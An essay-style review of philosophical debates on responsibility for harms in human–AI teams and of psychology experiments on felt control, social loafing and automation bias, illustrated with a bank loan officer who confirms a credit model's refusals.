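Storrs-Fox argues that the human staff may not form a group agent, so we may not be able to simplify matters by leaving the machines out and blaming the staff as a group. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals or actions of their own as a group, and replacing all the right-handed employees with machines would not give the left-handed ones any.

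The same reasoning counts against treating the officer and the model as a group agent. The two have no goals apart from the bank's, and the model's score and the officer's click explain each refusal well enough. By List's standard, many human-automation teams are not agents, and the candidate for collective blame is the organisation that runs them.

### Whether a machine can bear a share

List thinks a machine could in principle be responsible. He regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can meet his conditions for responsibility, he sees no reason why running on electronics should disqualify a machine. He did not think the systems of 2021 met those conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or human legal representatives take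 full responsibility.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, use the analogy between robots and groups to reach the opposite conclusion. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. On this view, if someone had secretly implanted a person's values, she would not be autonomous, however well she reasoned from them. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that because robots are products of engineering, they could not be responsible even if they had every capacity moral agency requires.

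This argument faces a difficulty because people do not choose their upbringing either. List points out that parents help make their children who they are, yet grown children are responsible for their own conduct. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to explain how engineering a machine differs from raising a child. One possible difference is that children can come to question what their parents taught them. But if a machine could also question what its engineers gave it, its origin alone would be a weak reason to excuse it.

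Other philosophers would give machines partial responsibility now. Hakli and Mäkelä describe two such proposals. In the first, a machine that shapes people's behaviour can be partly responsible for the results without being a full moral agent. In the second, people and machines form hybrid agents, and the machine is responsible for its part in what the hybrid does. More recently, according to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, the philosopher Hyungrae Noh has criticised theories built on human capacities such as intention and free will for making it practically impossible to hold either AI systems or the people behind them responsible.

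Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. This seems right. Causal responsibility comes in degrees, but even a very large causal contribution does not make something a fitting target of blame. List similarly argues that nobody should blame a hurricane merely because there is damage left to account for. The model may have influenced the refusals more than the officer did. That may help to excuse her, but it does not transfer any blame to the model.

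In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda argues that a supposed responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on how this dispute is resolved. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, the problem is one of responsible collective agency. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, it is the problem of many hands. He still considers some features of AI new, including its large training databases and the number of systems in use.

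This fits the bank well, where many people contributed to the refusals, but it fits less well when there is only one contributor. Suppose a programmer builds a learning machine alone, trains it on her own records and uses it herself, and it then harms a neighbour in a way she could not have foreseen. Matthias's argument that nobody had enough control applies to her as much as to a large company, even though nobody else contributed. Llorca Albareda could answer that hardly anyone works this way, since most developers depend on other people's data and software. His claim would then describe most real cases well, but it would not reduce one problem to another.

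### The machine as a supervised partner

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants machines a fairly sophisticated kind of agency but no responsibility. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules, and gives way to someone who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism and either defend its actions or change them in response, which Nyholm's cars could not do. AI agents built on language models can now produce a defence of what they did and revise it when a user objects, so this requirement no longer excludes machines as easily as it did in 2017. Whether these agents meet it depends largely on whether they understand the criticism.

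Nyholm's main claim is that these machines do not act alone. He compares two children whose parents are watching them. One is playing with toys because she wants to, so she is acting on her own. The other is raking leaves because a parent told him to, and Nyholm says he and the parent are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the second child because it does not decide for itself to make a trip.

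In a partnership like this, the person in charge is responsible. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervises it, so the adult is responsible. Likewise, someone who supervises a self-driving car and would take over if necessary is responsible for its driving. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it, the engineers are more likely to be responsible.

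The robbery comparison does not establish as much as Nyholm needs, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, whereas the loan officer did not want anyone wrongly refused. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves for a parent and hits a passer-by with the rake. The parent's blame would then depend on whether he should have foreseen the accident and was close enough to stop it. These are the knowledge and control conditions, and being in charge does not automatically satisfy them. Nyholm says he starts from cases in which the technology works as intended, and his account is most convincing for those cases.

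Nyholm points out that unpredictability does not excuse someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device, but this does not cover a bank that took only reasonable risks. He also accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of advanced machines altogether.

Nyholm suggests finding the responsible person by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and job roles matter too. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the answers can point to different people. At the bank, the officer can stop a refusal, the managers decide how much risk the model should accept, and the data team understands how it works.

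Those three at least work for the same bank, but a self-driving car may serve both a passenger who wants groceries and a company that wants to sell a driving service. Each has a partnership with the car but not with the other. De Jong concludes that even when the key people have been identified, it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among them. Nyholm admits that this question is very difficult and does not try to settle it.

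In *Instrumental robots* (2020), Köhler argues that human responsibility rests on people's use of certain kinds of agents as instruments, and he would drop the idea of partnership. His view doesn't require showing that a passenger and a car are collaborating, but it leaves open which person was using the model when the officer confirmed a refusal that her managers' settings had produced.

### Whether each partner must supervise the other

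Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that two people who work together share responsibility for the result because each supervises the other. Without mutual supervision, neither is co-responsible for what the other does. He applies the same rule to a person working with an AI system, so each must pay attention to what the other is doing and interpret it correctly. Nyholm's one-way supervision would not meet this condition.

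According to Cañas, this would require a machine to have sensors that record what the person does and some way to infer her state of mind, perhaps from her facial expression or pupil size. He also asks whether engineers could give the machine a "theory of mind", the ability to predict people's behaviour from a model of how they think.

Many machines already supervise people in the limited sense of detecting lapses and correcting them. Software at the bank could warn the officer that she had confirmed forty refusals in two minutes, or lock her screen until she opened a file. But a human colleague who supervises her also has a duty to do so, and others can criticise him if he neglects it. If the software failed to warn her, people could criticise only those who made, bought or maintained it.

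Warnings and overrides change the officer's own responsibility. Once the software has warned her, she can no longer say she did not realise how fast she was working. If it locks her screen and a qualified applicant misses a deadline, she did not control the delay. The design of the warning also matters. Cañas reports an experiment by Mishler and Chen that compared two alarms in automated cars. One required drivers to take over the steering, while the other required them to press a button to indicate whether the car was correcting itself properly. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they had to steer. A driver who misjudges the car's correction may therefore have a better excuse than one who fails to take the wheel.

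The condition itself is also a problem, because if people shared responsibility only when they supervised each other, a manager could escape it by never checking on her staff. That neglect is usually a reason to blame her more. The same goes for a loan officer who ignores the model. The condition is more plausible if it requires that someone had a duty to supervise and a fair chance to do it. This version applies to the officer and her managers, but not to the model unless a machine can have duties.

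Cañas also uses Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, according to which harm can result from a combination of actions that were not wrong in themselves. For example, a driver might do nothing because they think the car is about to brake, while the car keeps going. Cañas locates the responsibility in the bad design of the interaction. This is a good way to find out what went wrong, but a design cannot apologise or pay compensation, so someone still has to ask who designed the interaction and whether they should have anticipated the misunderstanding.

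### Whether blaming the group lets its members off

The applicants may care less about which theory is correct than about what each party could do for them:

| | Give reasons | Feel guilt | Make amends | Be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | For her own checking, but not for the model's score | Yes | She can apologise and ask for a review, but could not pay for hundreds of lost loans | Yes |
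| Loan model | It gives a score | No | Only if the bank retrains it | The bank can switch it off, but it would not suffer |
| Bank | Yes, through staff who investigate | Only through its members | It can pay compensation and change its policy | A court can fine it, at a cost to its owners and perhaps its staff |

Giving the model a share of the blame would do the applicants little good, because a model cannot feel guilt or put anything right. On Nyholm's account, they would turn to a person who can feel guilty and apologise, but that person may be an employee with little power and no money. The bank has power and money, but a person still has to make its apology. Parks (2025) argues in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* that people suffer a further harm when no recognisable human can explain, apologise or make repairs.

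Thompson warns against blaming only the organisation, as we would if we blamed the bank and had its chief executive apologise, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. The manager who set the quota would be judged the same as a clerk who had complained about it. Fines do not solve this, since individuals bear the cost whether or not they were at fault.

Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its report described the failures of American government agencies in detail but deliberately blamed no individual. One of the commission's leaders later explained that a list of culprits would have split its members and dominated the press coverage. Thompson finds the decision understandable but thinks it had drawbacks, partly because it made the report less useful as a guide for future officials.

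Blaming the group need not reduce the blame on individuals. On List's account, a company's responsibility is added to whatever its managers, owners and designers bear, so a court could fine the bank and the bank could still dismiss the manager. The practical risk is that once an institution has apologised and paid, few people inside it have much reason to keep looking for the individuals at fault.

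Thompson proposes appointing particular people to watch for faults in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and harm follows, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, and admits that the two aims conflict. At the bank, the people who know most about how the loan model can fail are probably the ones who built it, so they would not be independent.

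## How automation changes the operator's feeling of control

How responsible the loan officer feels is separate from how much she is to blame, which depends on what she knew and controlled. An officer who used to decide each loan herself might say that the model makes the decisions now, even though no refusal goes out until she confirms it. Psychologists call the feeling of being in control the sense of agency.

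In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes the feeling of control from the facts about who did what and from a person's judgment about those facts. People can feel that they caused something when they did not. They can also cause something without feeling responsible for it, as when some patients with frontal lobe damage reach for nearby objects but experience the movement as involuntary.

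### How the feeling arises

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what will happen, such as the path the arm will take. It then compares this prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the event, and if they differ, that feeling weakens. When the loan officer clicks "confirm" and the screen shows "refused", she sees what she expected, so according to the model she should feel that she caused the refusal.

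Haggard points out two difficulties with the idea that people feel in control when the brain's prediction matches what happens. A perfect match leaves a difference of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. People also seem to work out afterwards that they did something, much as they work out the causes of other events. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements because they had heard instructions for those movements beforehand. They had sent no command to their own muscles, so their brains had no prediction to compare. Wen and colleagues suggest that a driver who shares control with her car may feel in control as long as the car goes where she intends, even if it doesn't move exactly as her hands would have moved it.

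Many psychologists therefore describe two levels of the sense of agency. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) adopts an account with a basic, unreflective sense of causing an event and a conscious judgment of how much control one had. The judgment can take into account the wider situation, including who else was involved. The loan officer might clearly sense that her click sent the refusal and still judge that the model was in control.

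### Control ratings and temporal binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. But Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate their control differently across them, even when it felt the same. An operator may also have reasons to play down her control after something goes wrong.

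The main indirect measure of the feeling of control uses a distortion in time perception. In the classic version, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. She presses a key whenever she likes, and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks she reports where the hand was when she pressed the key, and in others where it was when she heard the tone. The experimenters compare these reports with those from blocks in which she only presses the key or only hears the tone.

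When the keypress causes the tone, people tend to place the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early. If a participant places the press 15 milliseconds late and the tone 45 milliseconds early, a 250-millisecond interval seems to her to last 190 milliseconds. This shortening is called temporal binding, or intentional binding. Haggard reports that it was absent when the movement was passive, which is why many researchers take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Newer experiments often leave out the clock and ask people how long the interval lasted.

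Binding seems to involve both prediction and later inference. According to Haggard, when a tone usually followed the keypress, people's perception of when they pressed the key shifted even on trials without a tone, so they must have been anticipating one. When tones were less likely, the shift occurred only if a tone sounded, which means the tone changed how people perceived an action they had already taken.

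*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) combined 75 published studies and found that the perceived times of the action and the outcome both shifted more when the action was more voluntary. The shift in the outcome also depended on other factors, such as whether the outcome was pleasant and how long it took to arrive. Binding measurements are noisy, so researchers have to average many trials, and an investigator could not use them to determine whether a pilot felt in control at a particular moment.

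### When software takes over the decision

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Their participants were 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. With the least automation, a trial went like this:

1. The participant watched her aircraft follow a planned route on a screen.
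2. Another aircraft appeared in its path, and the software marked it with a red circle.
3. She chose a new heading and entered it with a scroll wheel.
4. She pressed a button to engage the new heading, and a green light and a short sound confirmed this.
5. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message told her whether she had resolved the conflict.
6. She estimated the delay between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

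After each block of nine trials, she also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly she felt that she had caused the manoeuvre. The experimenters varied how much of the work the software did:

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Software | Participant | Participant |
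| Automatic decision and entry | Software | Software | Participant |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software |

With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer, which means that binding weakened, and they rated their own causal role lower. Participants who only had to engage the software's choice pressed the same button and waited through the same delays as those who had chosen the heading themselves, but the result felt less like their own doing. Their job was much like that of the loan officer, who also carries out a decision that software has prepared.

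The study was small, and the effect on binding did not appear at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues also found that the two measures were closely correlated within each participant (average coefficient −0.84). But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that both change steadily across four levels will be strongly correlated. At one of those levels, full automation, the participant did nothing, so low ratings there show only that people noticed they were not flying the plane.

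### When software improves the operator's performance

In other experiments, automation made people feel more in control. In a 2015 study by Wen and colleagues, participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square, and in some trials the computer ignored any keypress that would have moved the dot away from the square. Participants reported more control with this help than when the dot followed every keypress.

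Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, varied how much a computer helped people with a joystick task. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants tried to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage. If a participant's joystick movements would have put the cursor 100 pixels off centre, it appeared 67 pixels off at 33% automation, 10 pixels off at 90% and exactly on the centre at 100%. Participants had to keep moving the joystick because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial of about 17 seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control and how well they had done. The experimenters had not told them about the automation.

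Participants rated their control higher at 33% automation than with no help, and the ratings then levelled off. At 80%, 85% and 90%, the ratings did not differ significantly from ratings under full control. They were significantly lower only at 95% and 100%. But participants rated their own performance far higher at all these levels than with no help.

Ueda and colleagues explain the drop in the feeling of control with the comparator model. Participants had practised without help, so they could roughly predict where the joystick would put the cursor. With a little automation, the difference between that prediction and what they saw was too small to show reliably that something else was moving the cursor, and they took the good result as a sign of their own control. With a lot of automation, the difference became obvious and they felt less in control. The explanation is plausible, but the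 experimenters could only estimate what participants predicted. Ueda and colleagues also suggest that the turning point would vary with the task. Someone steering a tanker, which responds slowly and is hard to predict, might keep feeling in control at higher levels of automation.

These results are compatible with Berberian and colleagues' because automation can both weaken and strengthen the feeling of control. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) point out that automation takes real control away from the operator but also improves performance, and people feel more in control when they perform well. In the flight simulator, each increase in automation removed a whole step, and participants could see that they were no longer doing it. In the tracking task, participants kept doing the whole job while the computer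 quietly corrected their mistakes. With full automation, felt control was low in both tasks.

Hiding the help from participants probably contributed to Ueda and colleagues' results, but it may not have been essential. They cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more control with computer assistance even though they knew they were being helped. Ueda and colleagues collected only ratings, so their study cannot show whether binding would have followed the same pattern.

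If a bank's loan officer assessed each applicant herself and software corrected her arithmetic, she would probably feel that the decision was hers. If a model recommended the decision and left her to confirm it, her role would be closer to the operator's in the flight simulator, and she would probably feel less in control, however accurate the model was.

### When a partner might act

Automation can also change how much control operators feel even when it does nothing, if they know it might act. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants had to press a button to stop a ball before it rolled off a slope. In some trials they believed that a person in the next room could also stop it, though a program controlled this partner's actions. Participants felt less control over the outcome when they thought the partner could act, even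 though it was always obvious who had caused each outcome. Their brains also showed a weaker electrical response to news of the result, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants were monitoring outcomes less closely.

In a follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) found that people reported less control when they lost more points, but that a partner's presence lowered their ratings regardless of how many points they lost. This suggests that they were not simply shifting blame for bad results, since the drop should then have been greatest after the worst losses. The researchers think the partner interferes earlier, while people are deciding what to do. Having to consider what a partner might do makes it harder for people to choose their own action, and they then feel less in control of what follows. *Social Agency as a continuum*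 suggests that this loss of felt control may be one reason for diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané studied in bystanders.

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, tested whether a machine partner has the same effect. Thirty people sat opposite a small Cozmo robot and watched a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen. They could stop it by tapping a cube. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if it burst they lost the maximum. In half of the blocks, the robot could also stop the balloon. It was programmed to do so in 60% of those trials, and only if the balloon had completed 90% of its inflation and the participant had not yet acted. When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they reported less control if the robot could have acted than if they were playing alone.

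In a second experiment, Ciardo and colleagues replaced the robot with an air pump that could affect the balloon in the same way, and participants' sense of control did not fall. In a third, a robot and a human partner reduced the sense of control by similar amounts. They conclude that a machine has this effect only when people see it as an agent with intentions. However, the robot differed from the pump in other ways too. It woke up at the start of each joint block, and the experimenters told participants that it was trying to improve its score. A credit model that produces a number may seem more like the pump, while an AI agent that announces its next action may seem more like the robot.

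Le and colleagues found that even a partner with very little presence can affect a person's feeling of control. They ran two online experiments in which the partner, "Bobby", was a smiling emoji. A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it before it turned red. As in the balloon task, participants lost fewer points if they stopped it later, but they lost the most if they waited too long. When they stopped the circle, they heard a tone, and after a delay of about a second or less the circle turned green. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted, and rated their control from 1 to 100. When Bobby was playing, it could stop the circle on 30% of trials, but only after the circle passed 80% of its maximum size. The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

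| | Alone | Bobby only watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, experiment 1 (123 people) | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Control rating, experiment 2 (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced delay as a share of the real one, experiment 1 | 98% | – | 91% |
| Reproduced delay as a share of the real one, experiment 2 | 89% | 87% | 84% |

The binding figures come only from trials where participants stopped the circle themselves. With a partner who could act, people reported less control, as in the earlier studies. But they also reproduced shorter delays, which means binding became stronger. If both measures reflect the same feeling, they should not move in opposite directions.

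The evidence that the partner lowered ratings is much better than the evidence that it strengthened binding. Le and colleagues calculated how many times more likely their data were if the partner had an effect than if it had none. For binding, the figure was 2.3 in the first experiment and 3 for both experiments combined. For ratings, the combined figure was over 1,000. It is also less clear for binding than for ratings that the effect depended on the partner being able to act, because binding when Bobby only watched fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

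People who generally attribute human traits to machines also did not respond differently on either measure. This result doesn't quite fit Ciardo and colleagues' explanation, although a person's general attitude to machines may only weakly predict what she thinks of a particular partner.

Earlier experiments showed that control ratings and binding do not always agree, though Wen and colleagues also cite some in which they did. Le and colleagues adopt the account that ratings draw on what a person consciously knows about the situation, while binding comes from a more automatic link between her action and its effect. If so, a partner could affect the two differently.

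Le and colleagues suggest that choice strengthened binding in their experiments. A participant playing alone had to press the key to avoid the worst result, but one playing with Bobby could leave it to Bobby, so pressing the key was a choice. This would also explain why binding weakened in the flight simulator, where automation took choices away. It also fits an experiment in *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), where participants judged the interval between an action and its effect to be longer when another participant had ordered the action than when they had chosen it freely.

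### What binding measures

Some researchers doubt that binding has much to do with agency. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people either pressed a key themselves or watched a copy of their own arm press it. The interval before the tone seemed just as short when they only watched. Perhaps people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, and binding is strong after voluntary actions because people know those actions caused what followed.

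Woolford and Suzuki's experiment separated felt agency from binding more sharply than Le and colleagues' did. They tested 23 pairs of students. Each student used a motorised arm to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and the student estimated the delay. In some blocks she controlled the cursor alone. In others, the cursor followed the average position of her hand and her partner's, so each could feel the other pulling. In the remaining blocks, the partner was a computer that picked a button at random and pulled her hand towards it.

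At the end, the students rated how far they had acted intentionally, from −3 to +3. The ratings averaged 2.6 alone, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 with the computer. Their estimates of the delay did not differ significantly, averaging about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with a human and 488 with the computer. If binding measured the feeling of acting intentionally, the delay should have seemed longest with the computer.

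Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the event. The computer left students almost no control, but it moved smoothly and regularly, so they could tell when the button would go down. Among the human pairs, binding was stronger in students who said they had pressed the button intentionally, and also in students who tended to lead the movement. A leader is better placed to predict when the press will come.

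This result does not show that there was no difference. The students' estimates drifted towards the middle of the range when they shared control, which could have hidden a small effect. Woolford and Suzuki acknowledge that the students may also have intentionally followed the computer's lead.

Predictability doesn't easily explain the other experiments either. In the flight simulator, the delays after the button press were equally unpredictable at every level of automation, but binding weakened as automation increased. Bobby made it harder to predict who would stop the circle, which should have weakened binding if anything, but binding grew stronger. Choice explains both of those results but not Woolford and Suzuki's, since binding stayed about the same when the computer took away the choice of button. It is too early to choose between these explanations, because one study had 13 participants,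 another had weak statistical evidence and the third had a null result.

Le and colleagues agree that binding is a disputed measure, but argue that it can still indicate agency if experimenters hold the causal link between the events constant and compare voluntary actions with suitable controls. Zhao and colleagues' finding that more voluntary actions produce more binding supports this argument. But strong binding does not prove that an operator felt in control, because an engineer could produce it with a machine that was merely regular. Researchers who want to know whether an operator feels responsible still have to ask her, and should not use binding to show that her answer is false.

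### Felt control and actual responsibility

We cannot tell how much control a person had from their report of how much they felt, even if the report is honest and accurate. Ueda and colleagues' participants felt about as much control at 90% automation as with no help, although at 90% moving the joystick 100 pixels to one side moved the cursor only 10. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, participants sometimes watched the circle stop by itself and still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average.

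People can also feel less control than they have, and this error matters more for blame. Beyer and colleagues' participants could stop the ball just as easily when they had a partner, but they felt less in control of the result. The loan officer may likewise feel that the model refused the applicants, even though she could have approved each loan with a different click. On views that base moral responsibility on control, her responsibility depends on whether she could have acted otherwise or was able to respond to reasons in the file, and feeling less in control removes neither ability.

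Her feeling may be accurate, however. When Bobby could act, a participant who did nothing would not always suffer the worst result, because Bobby sometimes stopped the circle, so the outcome depended a little less on her. Similarly, if a second officer reviewed some of the bank's refusals, the first officer could correctly judge that she had less control over the outcome. A wrongful refusal would still be her doing if she confirmed it and nobody caught it.

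To find out how much control an operator had, an investigator would have to ask what would have happened if the operator had acted differently, and whether she had the time and information to do so. Her feelings may help explain her lapse. If her managers knew that the arrangement made officers feel like bystanders, that is also a reason to examine the managers' conduct. But her feelings cannot settle whether she is to blame. Haggard makes a similar point about the law. A court's verdict is a judgment of agency by outsiders, who can consider a defendant's own experience and still find against her.

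A stronger feeling of control is therefore not good in itself. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reports that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. Pagliari and colleagues think such illusions might help keep operators engaged, but that creating them deliberately raises obvious ethical questions. The bank could give its officer a slider that adjusted the model's score by a few points and almost never changed a decision. She might well feel more involved, but she might also blame herself for refusals she could not prevent.

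## How a machine partner changes attention and effort

A loan officer who feels that the model makes the decisions may also stop looking for its mistakes. Suppose an applicant has a steady salary and no missed payments, but the model wrongly recommends refusing the loan and she confirms it. Her manager might attribute this to laziness, too much faith in the model, or a sensible judgement that a good model needs little checking. The manager needs the right explanation to prevent similar errors and to decide whether she is to blame.

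### Three explanations for a missed error

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie et al., 2021) traces research on it to Maximilien Ringelmann, who had men pull on a rope in groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the further its pull fell short of the sum of its members' individual pulls. Explanations include diffusion of responsibility and free riding, in which people see that the job will get done without their full effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when they are only repeating the partner's work. A bank officer who rechecks an accurate model's output is in a similar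 position, unless the bank records which errors she catches.

Automation bias occurs when operators rely on an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two types of resulting error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a pilot on autopilot overlooks a drift in altitude that the instruments show. A commission error is following a wrong prompt. In a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Some researchers think people use the cue as a mental shortcut, and others think people trust the machine more than its record warrants.

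But the officer may be using her time well. If the model wrongly refuses one applicant in 200 and a proper check takes ten minutes, she would spend more than 33 hours on each error she found, even if she never missed one. She might help more people by spending those hours on borderline applications.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when her working conditions change:

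| | The partner becomes more reliable | Workload rises | Others can see each person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Less effort, because hers adds less | No clear prediction, though Cymek suspects more loafing | More effort |
| Automation bias | More reliance, even where other evidence contradicts the machine | More reliance, because the cue saves effort | More checking if the cue was a shortcut, but perhaps little change if she sincerely trusts the machine |
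| Reasonable allocation | Less checking, and more again once errors appear | Less checking only if her other work matters more | Little change, unless errors now cost her more |

All three predict less checking as the machine improves, so an experiment that shows only this cannot tell them apart.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. Forty-two students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in four blocks of 80 pictures of circuit boards. Each block contained 24 defects. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

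One group worked alone, while the other checked boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The inspection was staged, and the experimenters had chosen the marks in advance. They marked every defect in the first three blocks but left out five in the fourth.

Both groups searched nearly the whole board, uncovering between 87.5% and 92% of it on average. They also took about the same time, starting at around 19 seconds per picture and speeding up to 11. But students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Afterwards, both groups agreed that they had felt responsible for the task, put in a lot of effort and done a very good job, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Darley and Latané's students had likewise said that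 the other listeners made no difference to them.

Students working with the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that they put less mental effort into it and looked at the boards without fully taking them in. Earlier research found something similar. In a 2012 experiment with an automated assistant, some people called up the information that would have revealed an error, missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information was. Airline pilots in another study looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

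This reading is plausible, but the only evidence that the students put in less mental effort is that they found fewer defects, which is the result that lower effort is meant to explain. Cymek and colleagues propose measuring brain activity in future studies. The result itself is also weakly supported. They report a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce such a difference. That figure appears to count only differences in the direction they predicted, and counting both directions would roughly double it, to just above the usual 5% limit.

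The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Cymek's 2024 paper describes a well-established effect in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in hand luggage, often miss it when it appears. By the fourth block, students working alone had been finding defects for about an hour, while those with the robot had searched 240 pictures of boards with no unmarked defects. They might have done just as badly alone if the first 240 boards had been flawless. A third group working alone under those conditions would have tested this.

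Reasonable allocation of effort explains the results less well. A student who had decided that the robot needed no checking could have skipped through the pictures and finished early, but these students took as long as the others. The experiment cannot distinguish social loafing from automation bias, since a student may have treated an unmarked area as clean either because her own search seemed unnecessary or because she used the missing mark as a substitute for searching.

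These results don't show that the boards would have been safer without the robot. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects. In the fourth block, the robot's 19 marks and the 3.3 further defects that its partners found add up to about 93%, provided the partners left the correct marks in place. But the human check on the robot got worse, and people rely on that check when they say a person will catch the machine's mistakes.

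### When the partner is another person

Cymek's 2024 experiments used pairs of people and a task modelled on breast screening. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E, and a coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

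In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors could not see their partner's marks. In the nonblinded one, with 57, they saw marks they believed were their partner's. Cymek had scripted these marks, much like the robot's, to be perfect for three blocks and to disappear in the fourth.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found per block, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
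| Nonblinded: targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Nonblinded: seconds spent per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |

Inspectors did not loaf in the blinded experiment. In the nonblinded one, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors did, but not significantly less than people working alone. Most of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors spent longer than people working alone, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that first inspectors worked harder because a partner would see their marks, as research on social loafing predicts.

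Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over the whole experiment, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They may have wanted more evidence before marking something their partner had not. If the students with the robot did the same, some may have noticed a faint scratch and decided it did not count, which would reflect their confidence rather than their attention.

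The tasks were too different to show whether a robot weakens people's checking more than a human partner does. Second inspectors found almost as many targets as people working alone, but the letters were so hard to find that even people working alone missed most of them. The letters were also rare for everyone, while unmarked defects on the circuit boards were rare only for students with the robot. That difference is one more reason to suspect that rarity mattered on the circuit boards.

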